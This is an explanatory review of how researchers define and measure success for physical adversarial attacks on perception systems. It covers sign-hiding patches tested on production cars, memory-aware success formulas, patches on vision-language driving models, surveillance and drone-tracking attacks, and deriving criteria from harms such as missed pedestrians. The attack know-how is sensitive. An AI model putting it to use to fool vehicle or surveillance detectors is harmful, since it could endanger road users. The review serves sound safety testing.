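### Thirty tests on four cars

The study began with four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. To keep the cars anonymous, it lists five models, one of which is a decoy. The list includes a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. Car C1 recognises only stop signs, C2 recognises both stop signs and speed limit signs, and C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs.

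Carmakers don't publish their detectors, so an attacker has to design a pattern on another detector and hope that it transfers. Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had transferred in earlier physical tests: RP2, SIB and FTE. The 2023 simulations used the same three. The attacks' inventors hadn't released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice, designing one version of each on YOLOv5 and another on Faster R-CNN. The team tested all six versions on five combinations of car and sign, for a total of 30 tests of three runs each.

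The team drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the correct sign when a driver would need it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign.

| Attack | Success rate on unfamiliar detectors in the original paper | Tests in which it worked on the cars |
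|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

The cars recognised the plain signs in every run. Two attacks worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. That gives an overall success rate of 6.67%, about an eighth of the published average. FTE had the highest published rate, and its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

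The two successful attacks were the RP2 pattern designed on Faster R-CNN and the SIB pattern designed on YOLOv5, both against C2's stop sign recognition. When the team swapped the two detectors, both attacks failed on the same car.

The 100% and the 6.67% should both be read with some caution. Wang and colleagues say they can't calculate statistical significance for a single test because its three results are always the same. But the bound used for the simulated drives still applies. Zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%, and three successes in three runs with a true rate as low as 37%. The overall rate also depends on which cars the team could borrow or rent, and it would have been zero without C2.

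They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. To get that figure, they count the total sales of all five listed brands, including the decoy, and assume that every model of a brand behaves like the one tested. I'd treat it as a measure of the brands' popularity.

### A sign remembered for a minute

To test a car's memory, Wang and colleagues parked it, showed it a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where the sign had been. An ordinary tracker keeps an object for about 3 seconds at most, but C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. C2 kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed the spot, and all three cars displayed the speed limit when they passed the place where the speed limit sign had been. C1 did not retain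 the stop sign in any run.

The team suggests that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed. It can't be the only reason, because C1 had no such memory and still resisted all six versions. The only car that the attacks fooled, C2, remembered both types of sign. The patterns may also transfer badly to most of these detectors. The test can't separate the two explanations, because the team can't see what the cars detect in each frame.

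### Fifty frames

Suppose a car's camera records a sign in 50 frames during the approach, and a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. A hiding attack works in 95% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

So the attack fails in about 92% of approaches, although its success rate per frame is 95%. Now suppose an appearing attack makes the detector report a false sign in only 5% of frames. The probability that the car detects it at least once is

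1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The attack that looks nearly useless in a frame count succeeds in most approaches, and the one that looks nearly perfect seldom does.

Both results change a lot if the frames are not independent, or if the car needs more than one detection before it remembers a sign.

| How the 50 frames behave | Real sign hidden throughout | False sign remembered |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 8% | 92% |
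| Ten groups of five, with the same result within each group | 60% | 40% |
| All have the same result | 95% | 5% |
| All independent, but the car needs two detections in a row | 89% | 11% |

The per-frame rates are 95% and 5% in every row. Dependence between frames helps the hiding attack because its failures cluster in a few approaches, so the other approaches have none. It hurts the appearing attack because its rare detections also cluster. Requiring two consecutive detections has a similar effect, since isolated detections no longer count.

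C2 gives some indirect evidence that misses cluster on real cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which is about 450 frames at 20 frames per second. If the frames were independent and one detection were enough to register the sign, a pattern would have to work in 99.8% of frames to have even a 50% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. Two patterns hid it for the whole approach in three runs out of three, which is more plausible if misses in neighbouring frames are correlated.

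Differences in success rate between distances have the opposite effect from dependence. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack never works on one half of the approach and always works on the other, so its average success rate is 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern always fails because the car detects the sign in the half where the attack doesn't work, while an appearing attack always succeeds.

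### The formulas for hiding and appearing

Few researchers can borrow four cars, so Wang and colleagues propose two metrics that estimate the effect of memory from ordinary detector tests. The tester divides the distance d at which the detector can find the sign into n equal bands, and measures the attack's success rate per frame in each. The calculation also needs the vehicle's speed v and the shortest time t in which the car can detect and memorise a sign. The car then has

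m = d / (v × t)

chances to memorise the sign. With hᵢ as the success rate of a hiding attack in band i and aᵢ as that of an appearing attack, the system-level success rates are

SysHA = h₁^(m/n) × h₂^(m/n) × … × hₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)^(m/n) × (1 − a₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − aₙ)^(m/n)

SysHA is the probability that the hiding attack works every time, and SysAA is the probability that the appearing attack works at least once. If both attacks have the same success rate in every band, SysAA can't be lower than SysHA, because an attack that works every time also works at least once.

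When the rate x is the same in all bands, the formulas simplify to xᵐ for hiding and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ for appearing. With a per-frame rate of 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and appearing in 96.9%. This gap of 93.8 points widens with more chances. The per-frame rate is 46.9 points too high for hiding and 46.9 too low for appearing, which is where the team's figure of nearly 50 points comes from. The error can be slightly larger at other rates. At 67% per frame, hiding succeeds in only 13% of approaches, a difference of more than 53 points.

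Multiplying the chances assumes they are independent, as in the first row of the table of 50 frames. If failures cluster across neighbouring stretches of road, hiding attacks will succeed more often than SysHA predicts, and appearing attacks will succeed less often than SysAA predicts.

### Which earlier claims changed

Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs and measured them outdoors in six distance bands from 0 to 30 metres. They tested each attack against the detector it was designed for and against six detectors unknown to the attacker.

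| Attack | Known detector, per frame | Known detector, SysHA | Unknown detectors, per frame | Unknown detectors, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

They conclude that papers may not be justified in calling these attacks effective at the system level, even when the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector. An attack can fail because it is weak over a single range of distances. FTE, for example, hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres and 75% beyond 25 metres, but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres.

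RP2 and FTE have higher SysHA values against unknown detectors than against known ones, which is odd. This is probably because the value for unknown detectors is an average over six, so one detector that misses the sign at nearly all distances can raise it a lot, even if the attack fails on the other five.

The new metrics also reversed the ranking of SIB's hiding and appearing attacks. Against the detector SIB was designed for, the hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames and the appearing attack in 29.1%, but their system-level success rates, which account for memory, were 45.1% and 87.6%. Against unknown detectors, hiding worked in 38.9% of frames and appearing in 31.7%, but the system-level rates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

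The third claim concerned the nested pattern, which uses separate regions of a poster for long and short distances. Adding it to RP2's appearing attack raised the average success rate from 67.6% to 82.8% of frames, which seems a clear improvement. But SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked well enough at some point on the vehicle's approach.

### How fast does a car memorise a sign?

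All of these system-level figures depend on t, and nobody outside the carmakers knows its value. The parked cars memorised a sign after it had been in view for one second, so their t is at most one second and could be as short as a single frame. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged their results over 20 values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The average conceals a very wide range. Putting SIB's rates against its known detector into the formula for a car at 30 mph gives these results:

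| Shortest time to memorise a sign | SysHA for SIB |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 70% |
| 0.5 seconds | 50% |
| 0.1 seconds | 3% |

So SIB could be a serious threat to one car and nearly harmless to another with the same detector. A tester who reports SysHA should give it for several values of t instead of one average.

Speed matters in the same way, because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. With t at one second, reducing the speed from 30 to 5 mph lowers SIB's SysHA from 70% to 12%. The tests on the four cars were run at 5 mph for safety, so the 6.67% rate probably understates how often these hiding attacks would work at normal speeds on cars with spatial memorization.

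### When a detection comes too late

The formulas weight every part of the approach equally. This suits speed limit signs, which take effect when the car passes them. A car that first detects a sign from 3 metres away can still obey it, or be misled by it if the sign is false.

For stop signs, only detections in the system-critical range help the vehicle stop in time, and at 30 mph that range ends 15 metres before the sign. SysHA still counts a later detection as a failed attack. With t set to half a second, SysHA gives SIB a success rate of 50% over the full 30 metres but more than 99% from 30 to 15 metres, because nearly all of SIB's failures occur in the last 15 metres.

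That result shows that SysHA can make a hiding attack look much weaker than it would be at a junction. It is not a prediction that cars will run the stop sign, because the rates include signs that the detector would have missed without a patch, and they vary from test to test. In the 2023 study, SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in only about 10% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, against 99% here.

SysAA can err in the other direction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed false stop signs in a driving simulator and counted how often the car stopped for them. SIB's appearing attack caused no stops in 10 runs, and two versions of another earlier attack also caused none. Their own attack, DiffSign, caused a stop every time. They attribute the difference to range, since the simulated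 car detected SIB's pattern only at a short distance, too late to affect its decision. In a separate outdoor test, YOLOv3 detected DiffSign's pattern from up to 30 metres away but SIB's from only about 15.

A long memory wouldn't have helped SIB much, because a car that detects a false stop sign from close by passes it a moment later and then drops it from memory. For the same reason, the nested pattern looks more useful than SysAA suggests. The pattern raised the success rate between 15 and 20 metres from 66.9% to 88.3%, which could determine whether a car brakes.

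### False signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on their four cars, and they judged success from the display rather than from how the cars drove. Their results for appearing attacks come from research detectors and the formulas. The university's press release is less precise, saying the researchers showed that such systems can be tricked into missing real signs or seeing nonexistent ones, "leading to aberrant and potentially dangerous driving behavior" (UC Irvine, 2025).

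DiffSign filled part of this gap in November 2025. Ma and colleagues, who include two members of the NDSS team, used an image generator to design 60-centimetre posters that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. They tested two production cars from leading brands with a false 5 km/h limit and a false "children crossing" sign, placed in front of the car or to one side. They drove past ten times in each situation while someone in the back watched the displays. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because one detection could otherwise have counted several times.

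Appearing attacks succeeded 97% of the time and hiding attacks 6.67%, as one would expect if cars keep detected signs in memory. But the attacks are from different generations, and the cars may differ too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to memory. A fair test would use both kinds of attack, equally strong per frame, on the same car.

Ma and colleagues also use memory to argue that a modest success rate is enough. At night, their false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames, but they say spatial memorization could raise this to 100% at the system level. That is plausible for a car that memorises signs quickly, but they tested the production cars only on a sunny afternoon.

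An appearing attack, unlike a hiding attack, counts as adversarial only if people don't take the false sign for a real one. Without this condition, a good copy of a real stop sign would count, since it would fool any detector. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people, 21% thought that DiffSign's image contained a real sign, compared with 68% for an older method whose images included the word "STOP" and 90% for an actual sign.

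### What the display leaves out

Wang and colleagues inferred spatial memorization from what the cars displayed, without seeing how the cars stored signs. They tested it with the car parked and the sign in plain view. A moving car might need to detect a sign for longer before remembering it, or might drop a remembered sign if it reaches the sign's location and detects nothing there. On a public road, unlike on the roof of a car park, a car that also has traffic signs in its digital map could display a stop sign that its camera never detected.

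The two formulas also leave out mislabelling. Suppose an attack makes a car read a 30 km/h sign as 80 in ten frames out of 50. The limit the car stores depends on whether it keeps the earliest, latest or most frequent reading. Keeping the most frequent reading would defeat the attack, but if the car keeps the latest, a single frame could determine the stored limit. A tester would therefore have to find out which rule each car uses.

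It also matters whether the car acts on a sign or only displays it on the dashboard. In many cars the display only informs the driver, who can see the real road. The consequences are more serious if the car sets its own speed from the signs it reads or stops for them by itself, but neither of the production-car studies measured this. An informal test suggests that it can happen. *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) describes a video in which a YouTube channel used fake signs to change a Tesla's speed limit and create stop points where there were none. Tesla was rewriting the software at the time, so a tester would have to repeat the experiment on the current version to know whether it still works.

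## How is success defined for other systems, from drones to driving models without a separate detector?

The cars described so far use one component to detect objects and another to decide what the car should do, so a tester can check the detector's bounding boxes. Some newer driving models take camera images and produce a sentence, a command or a planned path, with no boxes for a tester to check. Other systems produce boxes but use them differently. A surveillance system may raise an alarm, a camera drone may follow a person, and a ship's crew may watch the same video as the detector.

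### Driving models that recommend actions in words

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on three vision-language models, which join an image model to a language model. Dolphins describes the scene in free text, OmniDrive adds 3D coordinates to its text, and LeapVAD lists the critical objects before deciding what to do.

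They used two scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. In one, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and a patch on a bus shelter's advertising panel is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drives at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right.

The researchers took a frame every half second from when the patch came into view until the car passed it, which gave 8 to 12 frames per run. A frame counts as a success only if the model recommends the attacker's chosen action, so stopping suddenly on the motorway would count as a failed attack. To measure detection, they searched each scene description for words such as "pedestrian" and "person", or "barrier" and "wall".

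| Model and scenario | Unsafe action recommended | Object named, no patch | Object named, with patch | Both unsafe and named, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, crosswalk | 73.1% | 92.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| OmniDrive, crosswalk | 71.8% | 89.7% | 34.8% | 6.6% |
| LeapVAD, crosswalk | 68.4% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 16.6% |
| Dolphins, highway | 79.2% | 88.5% | 47.9% | 27.1% |
| OmniDrive, highway | 75.6% | 91.2% | 58.3% | 33.9% |
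| LeapVAD, highway | 81.7% | 87.4% | 52.1% | 33.8% |

The last column is calculated from the others. If the recommendation is unsafe in 81.7% of frames and the barrier is named in 52.1%, both must be true in at least 33.8% of frames.

Without a patch, the models recommended an inappropriate action in only 3.8% to 6.3% of frames, so the patches had a large effect. But Fernandez and colleagues list no results for a random pattern, so it's unclear how much of that effect an ordinary bright poster would have produced.

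The longest unbroken run of successful frames averaged between 6.2 and 7.8, depending on the model and scenario. The researchers conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree wouldn't stop these attacks. That holds for frames half a second apart, but a camera running at 20 frames per second records nine more between each pair, and the recommendations for those frames could be different. The highway figures also don't fit the described set-up. At 85 km/h, a car takes 3.4 seconds to cover the 80 metres from which the billboard is visible. That is enough time for about seven frames, yet LeapVAD's longest run averages 7.8. Perhaps the simulated car slowed down.

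Fernandez and colleagues call the experiments closed-loop, but they report only recommendations and descriptions. They give no collision rate, so we can't tell how often the car would have hit the pedestrian or the barrier.

### Does a missing word mean a missed pedestrian?

A keyword search can produce both false detections and false misses. The list for the crosswalk includes "crossing", so "the crossing ahead is clear" counts as detecting the pedestrian, while "a woman is stepping off the kerb" counts as a miss. A description can also omit an object that doesn't affect the decision. Dolphins' descriptions omitted the barrier in 11.5% of highway frames without a patch, although its recommendations were inappropriate in only 3.8% of frames across both scenarios.

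Naming the object doesn't make the action safe either. For each model, the output in at least a quarter of the attacked highway frames named the barrier but still recommended turning towards it. A keyword-based criterion would count all of these frames as failed attacks.

A tester can check whether the model perceived an object by examining its internal data. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* for Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. They did not attack the model. In simulation, they compared each scene containing a stationary obstacle in the car's lane with an otherwise identical scene without it. A simple decoder reading the model's internal visual data could tell the two apart almost perfectly (0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

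The model's written reasoning had little influence on its planned path. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from lengthways to sideways, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. They caution that turning the vehicle also changed the image. The plan mostly followed the car's own recent speed. Adding a penalty for hitting the obstacle during path generation, without retraining, cut the share of colliding paths to 14.5%, which shows that the model was able to brake.

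So a tester needs separate criteria for whether the model perceives the object, mentions it and acts on it. Because 58.1% of plans hit the obstacle even without an attack, the tester must also subtract those failures, as in *AdvScene*'s attack gain.

Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, did separate these criteria for an attack, though one that garbles the model's text input and leaves the image alone. An attack on the reasoning succeeds if the meaning of the text changes by more than a set amount. An attack on the path succeeds if the path's error grows by more than a set amount compared with the same scene and clean text. These are results for Alpamayo 1, from recorded scenes in which the attacker could try many corruptions:

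| What the attack changed | Success rate | Collision rate in successful attacks | Change from clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated plan | 83.2% | 6.9% | −1.4 points |
| The path | 33.6% | 15.6% | +5.8 points |

The attack on the stated plan looks more than twice as strong, but its successes came with slightly fewer predicted collisions. In closed-loop simulation, with one random corruption at each step, the order of the success rates reversed, with attacks on the path succeeding in 72% of drives and attacks on the reasoning in 48% to 62%. The path criterion doesn't measure danger either, since a path can differ from the recorded driver's and still be safe.

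How closely a model's actions match what it says it will do varies between models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that for both Alpamayo versions, a stated left or right turn gave almost no information about which way the path went. Another model, AutoVLA, behaved very differently. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that even the most consistent model it tested failed to carry out at least one of its stated actions in half the scenarios.

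Testers should score the model's text output if a controller executes it as a command. If the car follows a path that the model generates separately, they should score that path or, better, how the car drives.

### When one score covers the whole drive

Tests of driving models often use a driving score, which *AD²* (2026) defines as the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. This score doesn't require bounding boxes, but it can give the same result for very different outcomes. If hitting a pedestrian halves the score, an attack that makes the car hit someone and then finish the route leaves a score of 50%, the same as an attack that makes it stop safely halfway. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports route completion and infraction rates separately, which distinguishes these two attacks.

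### Aerial surveillance and the alarm threshold

In aerial surveillance, people may never notice a vehicle that the detector misses. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patterns to hide cars in overhead images from a YOLOv3 detector. One pattern covers part of the roof, and another is a set of strips on the ground around the car. They filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone at 60 metres.

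They chose not to rely on ASR because they associated it with wrong labels, whereas their attacker wants the detector to find nothing. (Chow and colleagues' vanishing rate would have suited that aim.) They also considered AP hard to interpret here. Instead, they measured the drop in objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, which is also the score that the patterns are designed to lower. For each car,

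objectness reduction = (score before − score after) / score before

The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is the objectness reduction rate averaged over all cars. To score even cars that the detector no longer reported, the researchers lowered its threshold almost to zero and took the highest-scoring box that overlapped each car's original box enough.

| Pattern added digitally | AORR, optimised pattern | AORR, random pattern |
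|---|---|---|
| On the roof, side street | 71.2% | 29.0% |
| Around the car, side street | 81.4% | 22.0% |
| On the roof, car park | 87.8% | 51.3% |

In the car park, a random pattern halved the average score, so more than half of the measured reduction there doesn't depend on the adversarial design.

AORR doesn't show whether the detector still reports the car. At the study's objectness threshold of 0.5, a car whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 has lost a third of its score but still triggers the alarm. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is a reduction of only 18%, but it helps the attacker because the detector no longer reports the car.

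The same problem affects the printed patterns. Du and colleagues divided the average score with the pattern by the average score without it, and got ratios from 0.20 to 0.75. The ratio for the white car in the sunny car park was 0.746, so if its average score was 0.9 without the pattern, it was about 0.67 with it, still well above the threshold.

Even the average can mislead. Suppose two patterns both lower a car's average score from 0.90 to 0.63. One lowers it to 0.63 in every frame, so the detector never misses the car. The other lowers it to 0.36 in half of the frames and does nothing in the rest, so the detector misses the car half the time. Du and colleagues' third measure, the normalised detection rate, separates these cases:

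normalised detection rate = share of frames at or above the threshold with the pattern / the same share without it

They plotted this rate for a range of thresholds, which is useful because different operators may set the alarm differently. With a pattern, three of the cars in their photographs scored 0.288, 0.315 and 0.396. All three escape detection at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.3. As with a car that stores the signs it detects, one detection may be enough to raise the alarm, and a detection rate of 10% in video at 25 frames per second means two or three detections every second.

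### How the choice of score changed a conclusion

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of this work to find out whether simulating rain, fog and other weather while designing a pattern makes it stronger. Their physical results are the 2021 figures. They reported mAP alongside AORR. Without any pattern, the detector's mAP on the side street was 56.22%.

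| Pattern | mAP left, designed without weather | mAP left, designed with weather | AORR, designed without weather | AORR, designed with weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 5.98% | 4.10% | 72.59% | 53.76% |
| Around the car | 7.46% | 4.93% | 85.51% | 79.37% |
| On both sides of the car | 10.85% | 5.54% | 67.43% | 66.46% |

Woo and Lee conclude from AORR that simulated weather doesn't help, and they describe AORR and mAP as consistent. Both measures do show that every pattern works. But by mAP, the pattern designed with weather is stronger in every row, and in all three comparisons on test images with weather added. Whether simulated weather helps therefore depends on the measure. In the 2021 study, both AP and AORR had shown that it didn't help.

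Neither measure gives the share of cars that drop below the alarm threshold, which someone relying on the alarm would want to know. *ARMOR* still relies mainly on average confidence, but adds AP where false positives matter.

### Drones that follow a person

For drones that follow a chosen person, hiding the target can count as a failure for the attacker, because the operator can select the person again if the drone loses them. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) therefore study attacks that pull the drone closer. The drone judges distance from the size of the box around the person, so it flies forward if the box shrinks. The tracked person carries an umbrella printed with a pattern that shrinks the box.

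A flight counts as a success if the final distance is below a limit, and the limit depends on the intended harm:

- 9 metres to catch the drone with a net gun
- 6 metres to interfere with its camera using a projector
- 0.5 metres to make it crash into the umbrella

An attack that ends with the drone 5 metres away succeeds under the first two limits and fails under the last. In a single frame, the attack succeeds only if the box is small enough, lies entirely inside the umbrella and has enough confidence for the drone to act on it. Low confidence therefore makes this attack fail, although it would count towards success under a vanishing criterion.

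The best version succeeded in 53.6% of frames, averaged over many settings of the size and confidence limits. The researchers report a 100% success rate in real flights with a drone they had built, whose tracking model they knew. The two figures are compatible because the average includes very strict limits and each frame that brings the drone closer affects what it sees next. Whether a success is harmful depends on who is flying the drone, since the person with the umbrella could be escaping the police or a stalker.

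### Attacks that a person might notice

To succeed, an attack that hides an object from a detector may also need to go unnoticed by a person watching the same video. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) address this case for military systems in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. Their attacker has access to the camera's video stream and adds a faint pattern to the whole image. They state that the attack must be both effective and invisible to the operator.

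The conditions conflict, because a stronger pattern is easier to see. The team tested this on infrared video of military and civilian vehicles between 1,000 and 4,500 metres away. Protecting a ship or a site poses a similar problem, although the videos show only vehicles on land.

| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.59 | 72% | 70% |
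| 4 | 0.39 | 85% | 72% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 67% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 9% | 4% |
| 11 | 0.00 | 2% | 2% |

They chose a limit of 8, because the pattern became more visible from 9 upwards. The row for a limit of 4 is a warning about mAP. It fell by a third, but precision and recall were both slightly higher than without a pattern, so an operator would have had no fewer correct boxes to look at. (The differences in precision and recall are small compared with their variation.)

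A combined success rate could rank patterns differently from a detector test. Suppose a strong pattern hides 98% of vehicles but operators notice it in 60% of trials, while a weaker one hides 70% and operators notice it in 5%. The strong pattern can hide the vehicle and go unnoticed in at most 40% of trials, while the weaker one does both in at least 65%.

Van Lier and colleagues measured only the first condition numerically. They judged visibility by eye, and they acknowledge that trained operators might spot the pattern. Operators could also become suspicious without seeing it, if a detector that normally marks every person and vehicle suddenly marks nothing. The team therefore suggests that attacks on specific types of object could be important. Under a criterion that counts hidden objects, such an attack would score lower than one that hides everything, though it may be more likely to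 go unnoticed.

A proper test would need operators with a realistic workload. Someone checking a single video for tampering will notice more than someone watching eight screens and waiting for an alarm. The test would also need a time limit. If a boat needs five minutes to reach a ship, an attack the crew notices after ten minutes has succeeded, while one they notice after one minute may have achieved little.

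Software, like a human operator, can notice an attack. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) notes that a false detection with an absurdly small box is likely to trigger an anomaly detector, so it also measures how natural the box looks. It counts an attack that swaps one product for another as successful only if the original product disappears from the detections and the attacker's chosen product appears.

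## How should a tester choose and report a criterion?

Cars, drones and surveillance systems fail in different ways, so no single success criterion suits them all. But a tester can derive one for each system by starting from the harm and working back to the detector:

1. Name the harm.
2. Name the vehicle behaviour that causes it.
3. Find the perception failure that produces this behaviour.
4. State how long the failure has to last and where it has to happen.
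5. Only then set the thresholds and choose the unit to count.

Many attack papers start at step 5, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 because detector benchmarks use it. Safety engineers already work in the other direction. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) derives the requirements for a pedestrian detector from the accidents it could cause. The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The paper covers only accidental errors, but SMIRK is a good example because its design is public.

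### Emergency braking for a pedestrian

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When that time drops below 4 seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

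The harm is that the car hits someone, and the behaviour that causes it is braking too late or not at all. The perception failure is that the system accepts no pedestrian detection in time. This can happen even if the detector finds the pedestrian, because a patch that makes the image look unusual might cause the second network to reject a correct detection. If the tester measured only the detector's vanishing rate, that attack would count as a failure, although the car wouldn't brake.

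The required duration follows from the speed. Suppose the car is driving at 54 km/h (15 m/s) towards a pedestrian standing in the road. The camera check starts at 4 × 15 = 60 metres. With hard braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 metres, to stop. The attack therefore has to work for 41 metres, which takes about 2.7 seconds, or 27 frames at SMIRK's 10 frames per second. (The delay before the brakes respond would shorten this slightly.)

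A detection after that point still reduces the impact speed. If the car starts braking 10 metres from the pedestrian, it hits them at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 10) = 10.2 m/s, or 37 km/h instead of 54. A tester should therefore record the impact speed as well as whether there was a collision, as Borg and colleagues do.

The natural criterion is whether the car touches the pedestrian, judged once per drive. The US rule *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) uses the same criterion. In its tests, the car must brake by itself without touching a pedestrian dummy.

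### Braking for nothing

The opposite harm is that a vehicle behind hits the car after it brakes for no reason. False braking already happens without attackers. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes a US investigation into 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead, some of which stopped completely in the travel lane. False braking can also lead to the first harm if drivers switch the emergency braking system off, because the car then no longer brakes automatically for real pedestrians. According to the 2020 text of UN Regulation 152 on emergency braking, hosted by MarkLines, false braking should not be so common that drivers do this.

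In SMIRK, the camera check starts only after the radar has found an object on a collision course, so a flat poster that fools only the camera probably wouldn't make the car brake. The attacker would have to make the detector mistake a real object, such as a traffic cone, for a pedestrian. In a car that relies on cameras alone, the poster might be enough. Both cars show the same behaviour and harm, but the perception failure differs, so a fabrication rate would be relevant to the camera-only car and nearly irrelevant to SMIRK.

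The duration differs too. No step in SMIRK's published process requires several frames to agree, so a single false detection could trigger full braking.

| Step | Hitting a pedestrian | Braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The car injures or kills the pedestrian | A following vehicle hits the car |
| Vehicle behaviour | Brakes too late or not at all | Brakes hard with nobody in its path |
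| Perception failure in SMIRK | Accepts no pedestrian detection | Accepts another object as a pedestrian |
| Duration and place at 54 km/h | About 2.7 seconds, from 60 to 19 metres | Possibly one frame, within 60 metres and on a collision course |
| Success criterion | The car touches the pedestrian | Automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more |
| Unit | One drive | One drive |

The 0.25 g limit (about 2.5 m/s²) also comes from the US standard. In its false-activation tests, one of which uses a steel road plate, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that the driver's braking alone would produce.

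This limit applies to peak deceleration, so it doesn't distinguish a brief jolt from an emergency stop. Braking at 6 m/s² slows the car by about 4 km/h in 0.2 seconds and by about 43 km/h in 2 seconds. Both exceed the limit, so a tester should also report how much speed the car lost.

Missed pedestrians and false braking need separate success rates. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but judged false braking much harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can't counteract sudden full braking.

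### Why the thresholds come last

When Borg and colleagues tested the detector on new data, some detections of distant children had an IoU below 0.5, so they counted as false positives under the usual matching rule. But braking for a child is correct even if the box fits badly, so Borg and colleagues didn't treat these detections as examples of false braking. They would have done so if they had started from the IoU threshold.

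The same study shows why a tester should write the threshold down and keep to it. Under one requirement, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences. In the results table, however, the limit is 3% of sequences with two or more misses. With the check for unusual images switched on, 2.3% of sequences in the verification data had two or more misses, which is within the table's limit but above the 1% allowed by the requirement. Borg and colleagues report that the system met all its requirements.

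### Matching the attack to the criterion

A tester who has chosen contact with a pedestrian as the criterion might take an existing patch designed to lower mAP and count the collisions it causes. The count is a fair measure of that patch but weak evidence of what an attacker who wants a collision could do. The patch's designer had no reason to concentrate on the 2.7 seconds that matter, and most of the patch's effect may fall on distant people or on low-confidence boxes that the car ignores.

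If C(a) is the collision rate under attack a, the tester wants to know

worst-case collision rate = the highest C(a) over all attacks within the attacker's means

Any single attack gives only a lower bound on this figure. Suppose patch X lowers mAP by 40 points and causes a collision in 5% of drives, while patch Y lowers mAP by 6 points and causes a collision in 60%. A tester who selects the patch that lowers mAP the most will choose X and report 5%. Similarly, in the stop-sign simulations, attacks that caused no violations became dangerous once the researchers redesigned them for the right distances.

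Researchers who test defences already have a related rule. They are supposed to use adaptive attacks, which Shen and colleagues describe as attacks designed to get around a particular defence, often with full knowledge of how it works. In the standard reference, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose creators had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. In driving research, only three of the eight defence papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed included any adaptive test.

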